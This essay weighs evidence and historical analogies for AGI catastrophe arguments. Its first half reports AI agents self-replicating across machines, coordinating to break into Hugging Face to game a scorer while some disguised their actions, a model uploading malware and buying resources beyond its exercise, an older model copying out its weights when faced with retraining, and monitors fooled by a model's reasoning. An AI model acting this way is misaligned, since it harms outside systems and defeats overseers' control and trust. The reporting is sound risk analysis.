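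The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

RepliBench tests each skill separately, but an AI would need all of them in sequence to spread. If it had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. It might also have to avoid detection throughout.

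In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested hacking and copying together. They told an AI agent to break into a server, install a working AI model there and run it. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models improved from zero for GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

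The Claude and GPT results don't quite measure self-replication, because the agents had no access to their own files and installed a Chinese model called Qwen instead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more strictly, as deploying a complete, working replica, including the AI's own trained model, without human supervision. Qwen models could meet this standard because anyone can download them freely. One Qwen model that runs on a single high-end chip copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts.

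That model also copied itself across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction from the researchers, the agent on the first machine broke into the second and installed a copy, which attacked the third, and so on. Each machine had a different weakness, and the whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The last copy could still attack when the researchers stopped the experiment.

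With a larger Qwen model, such a chain was far from growing reliably. The model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. At the two lower rates, a copy would need an average of 11 to 17 attempts to produce another. The copy might have time for that many, since a successful attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect intruders. But each attempt would need a suitable target.

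The targets in the experiment were unusually easy. Each had one simple flaw and no active defenses, stored its passwords in a place rarely used on real servers, and had the powerful chips the model needed. The agents also knew where to find each target. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find vulnerable servers with suitable chips, and they think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

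Guan and colleagues used a setup somewhat closer to a real network. In June 2026 they reported building a worm that uses a freely available language model to plan a different attack for each computer. They released it into an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 seven-day runs. On average it copied itself to 62 per cent of the machines, and some lines of copies reached seven generations. It also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

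Only some of the machines had chips that could run the model. The worm used these machines to do the reasoning for copies on weaker devices, so it could spread to many more computers than could have run the model themselves. It ran entirely on stolen computing power, so no AI company could have cut it off. However, the researchers had given the machines known weaknesses, and a company that noticed the intrusion could have disconnected or repaired them. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

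These results are newer than most of the evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). That review covered 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies on it conflicted. The 2026 tests make the capability much harder to doubt, but they took place in artificial settings, which may not predict what happens elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues found the same weakness throughout the studies they reviewed. More realistic tests may never be possible, since no responsible researcher would release a self-replicating AI on the internet to see whether it survived.

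The evidence on whether models would try to escape is more limited. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an older model, tried to copy its own files out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. Researchers had first trained it on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. Such experiments show that particular circumstances can make a model try to escape, but they don't measure how often those circumstances would arise in ordinary use.

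### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on an exercise in exploiting software flaws and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR staff members and a colleague from another research group spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

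METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They tried to cheat, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got their answers. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

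Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they recognized that it was outside their task. Yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours quickly joined in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. When one approach to cheating failed, they tried others. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents disguised what they were doing.

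The agents acted without human decisions, adapted, and gained unauthorized access to computers. But the group grew mainly by recruitment, as more agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found the message board. The agents depended on computing time from OpenAI, and when a large fraction of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

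The agents' shared knowledge outlasted some of the agents. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, a new agent with the same task took over its research and became a leading organizer. Work could therefore continue without any agent copying itself, as long as OpenAI kept starting new ones. METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI has reported that agents later broke into more of its systems. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warn that it was often unreliable.

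In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models, each working as a single agent, had entered other organizations' systems during security exercises. The cases involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were given a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

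In the most troubling case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious program to a public software library. It needed an email account to register and a phone number to open the account, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy the number. When this failed, it found a free email service and completed the upload. Fifteen systems installed the program, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

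This is a small but clear example of acquiring resources as a means to an end. The model was not trying to get rich or spread, and Anthropic found no coordination, concealment or goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases. Anthropic attributes the cases to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their surroundings were real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs, the model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

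Another model did stop its attack once it realized the target was real. That may have been luck, because when researchers reran the model from the same point, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic made this assessment itself, but has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

In both companies' incidents, agents caused harm that nobody had intended. The agents were doing hacking exercises without some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often agents would cause such harm in ordinary work. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases, but isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after AISI had deliberately given it internet access for a test.

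None of these agents had to support itself for long. To do so, an agent would have to pay for or steal computing power month after month, replace lost copies and outlast people trying to remove it. An agent that broke into a company for a day would have met few of these requirements. The replication tests covered some of the others, but on easy targets and for a week at most.

### Pathogens, hardware and defenders' copies

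Self-replication separates AGI from bombs more clearly than from pathogens, and Joy put genetic engineering on the same list as robotics. A new virus can reach every continent within months, and anyone it infects can pass it on. It needs no expensive chips, and its hosts can't be shut down as computers can. If only the ability to spread from one release mattered, biology would deserve at least as much alarm as AGI, and perhaps more for now.

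Unlike an AGI, a pathogen can't plan a way around a quarantine or search for the people it has missed. This difference may matter less for civilizational devastation than for extinction. A pathogen that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's standard for devastation without any planning, but remote communities and people with natural immunity might survive even a much deadlier one. An AGI with the goal of killing everyone could search for those survivors. The argument that AGI is different in kind is therefore strongest for extinction, although present systems provide the weakest evidence for that outcome.

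AGI's dependence on hardware is currently a safeguard. Few servers on the internet have chips suited to running capable models, and governments could cut the power to large data centers. But Air and colleagues note that capable models are shrinking while suitable chips are spreading, and that some of the models they tested are small enough to run on the best home computers. The safeguard would last longest if an AI needed a data center to be dangerous, because an AI small enough to hide in ordinary computers would then be too weak to devastate civilization.

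Noticing the spread early would also help. An AI whose copies doubled every 12 hours would reach a million copies in ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intruder. A program on a million computers would presumably attract attention sooner than an intruder in one company. Removing it could still disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, which might have to shut down computers they rely on.

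Defenders can also copy their AI, and because they usually own the hardware, their copies would probably outnumber those of an escaped AI. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. Having more copies would make it much harder for an escaped AI to grow, but would not guarantee safety, because an attacker might need only one overlooked weakness.

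This defense works only if the escaped AI can't win over the defenders' copies. Copies of one model tend to share its flaws, so an argument or trick that works on one may work on all of them. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but most of those on the message board joined the attack within a day. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning to catch reckless behavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. Defenders would be safer using several kinds of AI and other checks than relying on a million copies of one model.

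## What past warnings about dangerous technologies show

No forecast that AGI will destroy the world can be checked yet. But people have reasoned similarly about earlier technologies, and some of their forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

### Threatening war to stop the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people expected the Soviet Union to build its own and a nuclear war to follow, and they concluded that the West should use its lead while it lasted. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act has much the same form.

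In a letter of 1 September 1945, Bertrand Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it (Perkins 1994, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*). In October he published a milder version, proposing an international confederation that the Soviet Union could join. He thought war would be justified if it still refused after time to reflect. In December 1947 he said that a Western alliance should tell Russia to join or face war, and he was inclined to think that Russia would give in.

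Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins thinks it does, but stresses that the proposal was conditional and that in public Russell usually expected the threat to work. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he did not, because he wanted a threat in order to avoid a war. There is a real distinction between threatening war and advocating it, but it depends on how likely the other side is to yield. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

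By 1948 Russell no longer thought the Russians would yield to the threat of war. In a private letter to an American correspondent, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell, 1948), he wrote that he expected them to overrun Western Europe in a war, send nearly all its educated people to labor camps and leave it "lost to civilization for centuries". He still thought war would be worthwhile. For some years he denied having supported preventive war, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

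The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, attached no conditions to bombing Russia. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark comes from an article that *Life* magazine published after his death in 1957, so his exact words are uncertain. Time's *The Nation* described similar talk at cocktail parties of dropping the bomb on Russia at once, which some people defended as the quickest route to world government.

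The Baruch Plan was the peaceful version of the same idea. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet government, which was working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. Russell began calling for threats of war over inspection as soon as the Soviet government rejected the plan.

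The American government neither attacked nor issued an ultimatum, although Perkins notes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks. The diplomat George Kennan argued for patiently containing Soviet expansion and warned that public threats could make it impossible for the Kremlin to back down even when it wanted to. In April 1950, NSC-68, a policy document for President Truman, rejected preventive war, partly because a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper for the US Defense Department, identifies the moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason for American restraint.

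The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Bostrom notes that spies helped, but that the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without them. About 70,000 nuclear warheads existed at the peak of the Cold War, but the war Russell feared has not happened.

The absence of a nuclear war so far does not show that he overestimated the danger. If the chance of nuclear war between 1949 and today had been 50 per cent, the world would have had an even chance of avoiding it. Suppose that a preventive war would have killed 30 million people and a later nuclear war 600 million. Starting the first war would then have saved lives on average if it made the second more than 5 percentage points less likely. The world's survival does not show that someone who accepted this calculation in 1948 was wrong.

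The better objections rely on what people knew at the time. Attacking would have made a terrible war certain in order to prevent one that might never come. It might also have failed. Time's *Background For War* argued in 1950 that the Soviet leaders could abandon their own ruined cities and set up new centers of power in Western Europe. Even a victory would not have lasted unless somebody then stopped every other country from ever building a bomb.

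The length of the American lead was also hard to predict. The strategists Russell consulted told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb sixteen months after he passed this on. A developer who planned to use an aligned AGI before competitors caught up would have to make the same kind of estimate, probably with less information.

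### A bet on a million casualties

The astronomer Martin Rees put a date on his warning, which Russell never did when he warned of nuclear war. In 2002 Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. He posted the prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, and in 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

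Ostertag reproduces the terms in *All We Have Is Each Other*. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. The casualty count would be the highest figure from three health agencies. It would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so a million casualties could mean far fewer than a million deaths. Bostrom's standard of devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths, is at least 1,200 times as high.

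In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees argued that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, so steady progress over many years can end in one sudden loss. He also thought rules on research were impossible to enforce everywhere, and feared that if something could be done, someone, somewhere, would do it. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought pessimists have an unfair advantage, because people see them as serious and responsible and optimists as naive.

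His other argument was that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before. But a similar accident may already have happened. An influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It may have killed several hundred thousand people.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. Pinker won the bet if the virus passed naturally from animals to people, and Rees won if it escaped from research in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favored an animal origin, but the two men immediately agreed to wait for clearer evidence.

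Anyone waiting for the question of COVID's origin to be settled might have to wait forever. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reproduces an article by 23 members of the group that advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on the question. After nearly three and a half years of work, the group concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how well each explanation accounts for the known facts, such as the city where the outbreak began and two features of the virus's genetic sequence.

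Weissman calls his estimate crude, and this kind of calculation depends heavily on judgment. If six independent facts are each three times as likely under one explanation as under the other, together they favor it by 729 to 1, but if each is only one and a half times as likely, the ratio falls to about 11 to 1. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both bettors, later expected Rees to lose the bet, though he thought this would probably be the wrong result.

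The outcome of the $400 bet matters less for the vulnerable world hypothesis than what kind of event Covid-19 was. A laboratory origin would show that well-meaning professionals can start a pandemic by mistake, but not how many people want to start one. WHO estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly one eightieth of what Bostrom's standard requires.

### What Aum Shinrikyo did with its money

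Aum Shinrikyo had many members who wanted to start a catastrophe. It began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and became a cult. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first promised to avert the apocalypse, then said that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided to hasten it. The turning point seems to have been Japan's 1990 election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

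Aum Shinrikyo had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, according to Olson (1999), and one leader estimated its worth at about $1.5 billion. It recruited scientists and engineers, although most were young and inexperienced. It ran factories, bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and acquired land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with imprisoned members to explain why the cult's biological weapons failed. In 1990 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, one of the most powerful poisons known. It made perhaps 450 metric tons of liquid and sprayed some of it from trucks near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, but nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult also made 10 to 20 metric tons of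 liquid containing anthrax bacteria. When it sprayed this liquid in 1993, neighbors complained of the smell, but the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in vaccines.

Bleek thinks these attempts would have failed for several reasons. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. If it had, it would still have struggled to grow the bacteria, protect its own members and spread the product through the air. It also avoided ordering strains from legitimate collections because it feared leaving a trail. Another planned attack failed because the member responsible decided not to load the sprayers.

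The cult's chemical weapons did kill people. In June 1994 members killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto by releasing the nerve agent sarin near the homes of three judges who were about to rule against the cult. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Olson gives the toll as 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, while Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult had designed a factory to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but an accident had shut it down. Members made the Tokyo batch in a hurry because they knew police raids were coming.

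The two attacks killed about 20 people. If the cult spent $10 million on its weapons, which is a guess, that comes to $500,000 per death. The cult had that much money and sincerely wanted the apocalypse, but civilizational devastation would have required tens of millions of times as many deaths.

The cult's failure is good evidence that money, trained staff and determination were not enough in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence that a competent group would have failed. Bleek attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and an experienced adviser could have pointed out some of its mistakes. The police were also slow. They collected samples after neighbors complained in 1993 but did not test them until after the subway attack. The cult kept trying for five years despite repeated failure.

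### Biological attacks on record

In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analyzed a database of attacks, plots and threats by ideologically motivated groups and individuals. The database lists 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Chemical events killed 965 people, and the 18 nuclear events killed nobody.

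Other counts are lower, such as the 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019 in *From pandemics to preparedness*. Tin and colleagues' count is higher partly because they include plans and threats, and classify events by the weapon people intended to use, even if they never obtained it. Ricin, a plant poison that can't spread from person to person, accounts for 51 of their 123 events.

The bioterrorist attack that made the most people ill was crude. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh infected 751 people in Oregon with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, and nobody died. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the American anthrax letters of 2001. They killed five people, and investigators concluded that the sender was a government biodefense researcher who had taken the anthrax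 from his laboratory. The University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* reports that, after the letters, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No biological attack on that scale followed.

Averages from such a record can mislead, for the reason Rees gave. The 123 events killed an average of 0.15 people each. Suppose each had carried a one in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that killed ten million. The expected toll would have been 10,000 deaths per event, but there would still have been an 88 per cent chance of no such epidemic. Most of the plots could not have started an epidemic, since they involved poisons, sewage or empty threats. That makes the past less frightening, but it also means very few people have seriously tried, so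 the record can't show how often a serious attempt would succeed.

### What 81 safe years can prove

No event since 1945 has met Bostrom's standard of devastation. If the risk was the same in each of those 81 years, the yearly risk was below about 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it had been higher, the chance of 81 years without such an event would have been less than 5 per cent. The limit comes from a statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of years without an event.

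This is a weak limit, since a civilization with a yearly risk of 3.7 per cent would have a median survival time of only about 18 years. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that devastation has been likely in every decade since Hiroshima, but much weaker evidence against more moderate fears. The chance of 81 safe years is 44 per cent with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 92 per cent with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. Survival is about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is a weak reason to favour it.

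A longer record gives a tighter limit. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the same rule puts the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, below about one in 100,000 a year. Bostrom says he knows of no human civilization destroyed by its own inventions, although European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Australia. But earlier societies had nothing like nuclear weapons, so their survival is little evidence that nuclear weapons are safe, and there is no record at all for technologies that nobody has built.

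### Observers who could not have seen a failure

People who look back at their own history will always find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous that history was. If a war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be here to look back. This is an observer selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that this effect, which they called the "anthropic shadow", makes people underestimate the likelihood of disasters that would have wiped them out.

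How far this weakens the evidence is disputed. On the strongest view, survival is no evidence about the risk of extinction, because any observers would find that they had survived. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests otherwise. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

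His reasoning can be illustrated with a million inhabited planets, half with a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and half with 5 per cent. After 81 years, about 222,000 of the safer planets and 8,000 of the more dangerous ones would still have people. A survivor who didn't know which kind she lived on could be about 97 per cent confident that it was a safer one. Her survival is evidence of a lower risk, even though she could not have observed her own extinction.

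Defenders of the stronger view can reply that we know of only one inhabited planet, and that anyone there who asks how risky it was will find that it has survived, however high the risk. But a woman born in 1940 could have died in the Cold War, so she can presumably treat her survival as ordinary evidence. Her grandson, born in 2005, would never have existed if humanity had died out before then. On the stronger view, the two might have to draw different conclusions from the same history books, which is hard to accept.

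The effect matters much less for Bostrom's standard than for extinction, because an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent to record it. The absence of such events therefore still counts as evidence, and the limit of 3.7 per cent changes little.

Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because people survive to describe them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If the world had faced ten crises since 1945, each with a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, its chance of getting through them all would have been 35 per cent. If the chance of war in each had been one in 100, it would have been 90 per cent. Historians can establish what happened in a crisis much more easily than how close it came to war.

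### When past rates stop being a guide

All these limits assume that the risk stays constant, which people who believe in a falling threshold deny. Suppose the yearly risk has doubled every ten years and has now reached 1 per cent. The chance of surviving the past 81 years would have been about 86 per cent, so our survival so far is what we would expect. If the doubling continued, the chance of surviving the next 30 years would be only 34 per cent. Someone who judged the risk by past survival would not notice the increase until late.

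This reply is logically sound, and it would apply if a new technology removed the obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. But people can defend any failed prediction of danger this way, by saying that the danger was low before and is about to rise. Forecasters in the 1960s who expected dozens of nuclear states could have extended their deadline by another ten years, and so could those who predicted mass-casualty terrorism after 2001.

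If a predicted disaster hasn't happened by its deadline, that is evidence against the theory behind the prediction, even if it can't refute the theory. Anyone who moves the deadline should therefore also become less confident. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views. On the first, the threshold is falling fast and there was a 50 per cent chance of a major attack by now. On the second, there is no such trend and the chance was 0.5 per cent. If no major attack has happened, their credence in the first view should fall from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent, and after a second missed deadline with the same odds, to about 20 per cent.

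People who expect the threshold to fall can also name the signs they expect before a catastrophe, such as falling costs, more serious attempts or novices who succeed in laboratory trials. Small attacks may be a poor warning sign for a pathogen that spreads by itself, because the first successful attack could be enormous. One sign for the AGI proliferation argument is how quickly the cost of matching an existing AI system falls.

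## Whether the AGI argument proves too much

Nobody can check yet whether AGI will destroy the world, but critics can test the reasoning behind that fear by applying it to technologies that people have already lived with. The parity objection does this in five steps:

1. The AGI proliferation argument starts from certain premises, chiefly that a technology keeps getting cheaper and that one careless user could cause a catastrophe. It concludes that somebody must take drastic action to stop everyone else from using it.
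2. Other technologies met the same premises, or seemed to at the time.
3. The same reasoning would therefore have justified drastic action against them.
4. Such action would have been wrong.
5. So either a premise was false or the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

If a premise seemed true of an earlier technology but was false, people may be making the same mistake about AGI. If all the premises were true and drastic action was still wrong, either ordinary measures must have been enough or drastic action must have been worse than the danger.

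Critics don't have to say which of these it was. A calculation that ends with 1 = 2 contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because God is the greatest being anyone can conceive of and a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Philosophers still disagree about which step of Anselm's argument fails, but many accept that Gaunilo gave good reason to think one does. Anselm answered that his reasoning worked only for God. Defenders of the AGI proliferation argument can give the same kind of answer, but they have to say what makes AGI special and why the difference matters.

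The objection depends on how well nuclear weapons fit the argument's premises. Suppose a critic is 90 per cent sure that drastic action against nuclear weapons would have been wrong, and 80 per cent sure that they met all the premises. The chance that he is wrong about either is at most 30 per cent, so he should be at least 70 per cent sure that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If he is only 10 per cent sure that nuclear weapons met the premises, the objection may establish nothing. He also can't reject drastic action just because the world survived without it, since it may have survived by luck.

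### Christiano's comparison with industrialization

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that even an aligned AGI would give its owner so much power to reshape the world that other people could reasonably see its launch as an attack on them. Paul Christiano objected in a comment that the most basic version of this argument also applies to industrialization, or to any technology that changes the world and speeds up further change.

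He allowed that it might in some sense be right to call industrialization an act of aggression, and factories did help a few countries conquer many others. But he thought the response this implies might have been counterproductive. He also warned that anyone who treats a rival's progress as the first stage of an attack has an excuse for preemptive war in almost any situation. He thought it more robust to make sure somebody builds a good AGI product than to try to prevent anyone from building a bad one.

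Christiano explicitly set alignment aside, so his comment doesn't answer Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on alignment being hard. A factory can pollute a river or make weapons for a conqueror, but it can't pursue goals of its own. As another commenter pointed out, somebody will eventually build an unaligned AGI by mistake, however many good ones there are. The comparison with factories does count against looser arguments that rely only on how powerful AGI would be and how quickly it would change the world.

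Christiano thinks there is a case for developing AGI more slowly, but he bases it mostly on features that set AGI apart. One is the risk of relying on it for armies and police forces. A state that refuses to use a powerful technology falls behind criminals and enemies who use it. This was also true of industrial weapons, but governments could use those without fearing that the weapons would stage a coup. If AI is too unreliable or too poorly aligned for soldiers and police to depend on, a state can't use it safely or keep up without it. He thinks nobody should develop it in that case.

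The other feature is speed. Industrialization took more than a century, so slowing it by a tenth would have delayed its benefits by a decade or more. If AI goes from negligible to transformative in ten years, slowing it by a tenth would delay its benefits by a year and give laws and institutions an extra year to adapt. Christiano says this supports only modest delays. Small improvements in governance could make up for a six-month delay, but he thinks only potentially catastrophic or irreversible harm could justify a ten-year delay.

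The essay's author also replied that an army with guns depends on soldiers who believe in its cause and can mutiny, while an army of aligned AGIs would carry out its owner's wishes exactly. This is a good reason to fear AGI, but also to fear a pivotal act, which would give that kind of obedient force to whoever finished first.

### Five conditions

Yudkowsky's argument would be strongest for a technology that met all of these conditions:

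- One use is enough to devastate civilization.
- The cost of building it keeps falling.
- Attack stays ahead of defense.
- Ordinary people, companies or governments gain by building it.
- Catastrophe comes without a smaller disaster beforehand to warn people.

| | One use is enough | Cost keeps falling | Attack stays ahead | Ordinary actors gain | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No, unless it starts a war | Mostly no | Yes, with little dispute | States do, private people don't | No, there were warnings |
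| Engineered pathogens | Yes for the worst conceivable ones, but whether anyone could make them is disputed | Yes for DNA and knowledge, disputed for skill | Disputed | Rarely | Disputed |
| Computer attack tools | No, with little dispute | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No, there were warnings |
| Industrialization | No | Yes | Only at first | Yes | No, there were warnings |
| AGI | Very disputed | Yes, but how far is disputed | Very disputed | Yes | Very disputed |

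Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to AGI on defense, since Bostrom thinks that protection against nuclear explosions may never be possible. The world has relied instead on deterrence and on controlling a rare material. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that this control required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent.

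Some skeptics doubt that mass killing has become easier. Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. This is more plausible than it sounds, since an arsonist in a crowded theater could kill hundreds of people in the 1820s. But the claim describes only past attacks, and a single transmissible pathogen would make it false.

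Computer attack tools are cheap and useful to criminals, spies and security companies. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the first computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and repairing software faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

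AI may upset the balance again. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws by itself, some in decades-old code. Fortune (2026) reported in April that more than 99 per cent of them were still unrepaired, and quoted a critic who said weak spots are easier to find than to fix. But the 99 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model, and software makers had had little time to respond by then, so it doesn't show that defense can't catch up.

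The clearest historical support for the parity objection is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption. The government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their communications from the police, so it restricted exports, proposed that every system include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Acting on the fear of a powerful technology spreading to everyone looks mistaken in this case, but no single use of encryption could have devastated civilization.

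Industrialization was also profitable and cheap to copy, and it did enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. A boiler explosion killed the people on one boat, and everyone else could then demand better boilers. Countries without industry could also build their own, as Japan did, though many lost their independence first.

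The least disputed points about AGI are that it is getting cheaper to build and that its builders stand to gain. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose drastic action, agree that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making powerful AI easier to build. Nielsen observes that everyone able to help build it has an incentive to do so, even if the result endangers everybody. He adds that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-hungry people to found what became the leading AI companies.

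It is much less clear whether one AGI could devastate civilization. One reply to Yudkowsky is that Russia has thousands of geniuses, a large army and plenty of factories, yet it probably couldn't take over the world, so an AGI would have to be far more capable than people to succeed. This is a fair point about conquest, but it applies less well to devastation because Russia could already devastate civilization with its nuclear arsenal. An AGI would first have to obtain a comparable means of destruction, and the tests of replication and hacking don't show that it could.

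There have already been warnings. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only later, and the institute cites them to show the danger of underreporting. These incidents could serve the same purpose that boiler explosions once did, if people hear about them. Such warnings would be less useful against an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to win.

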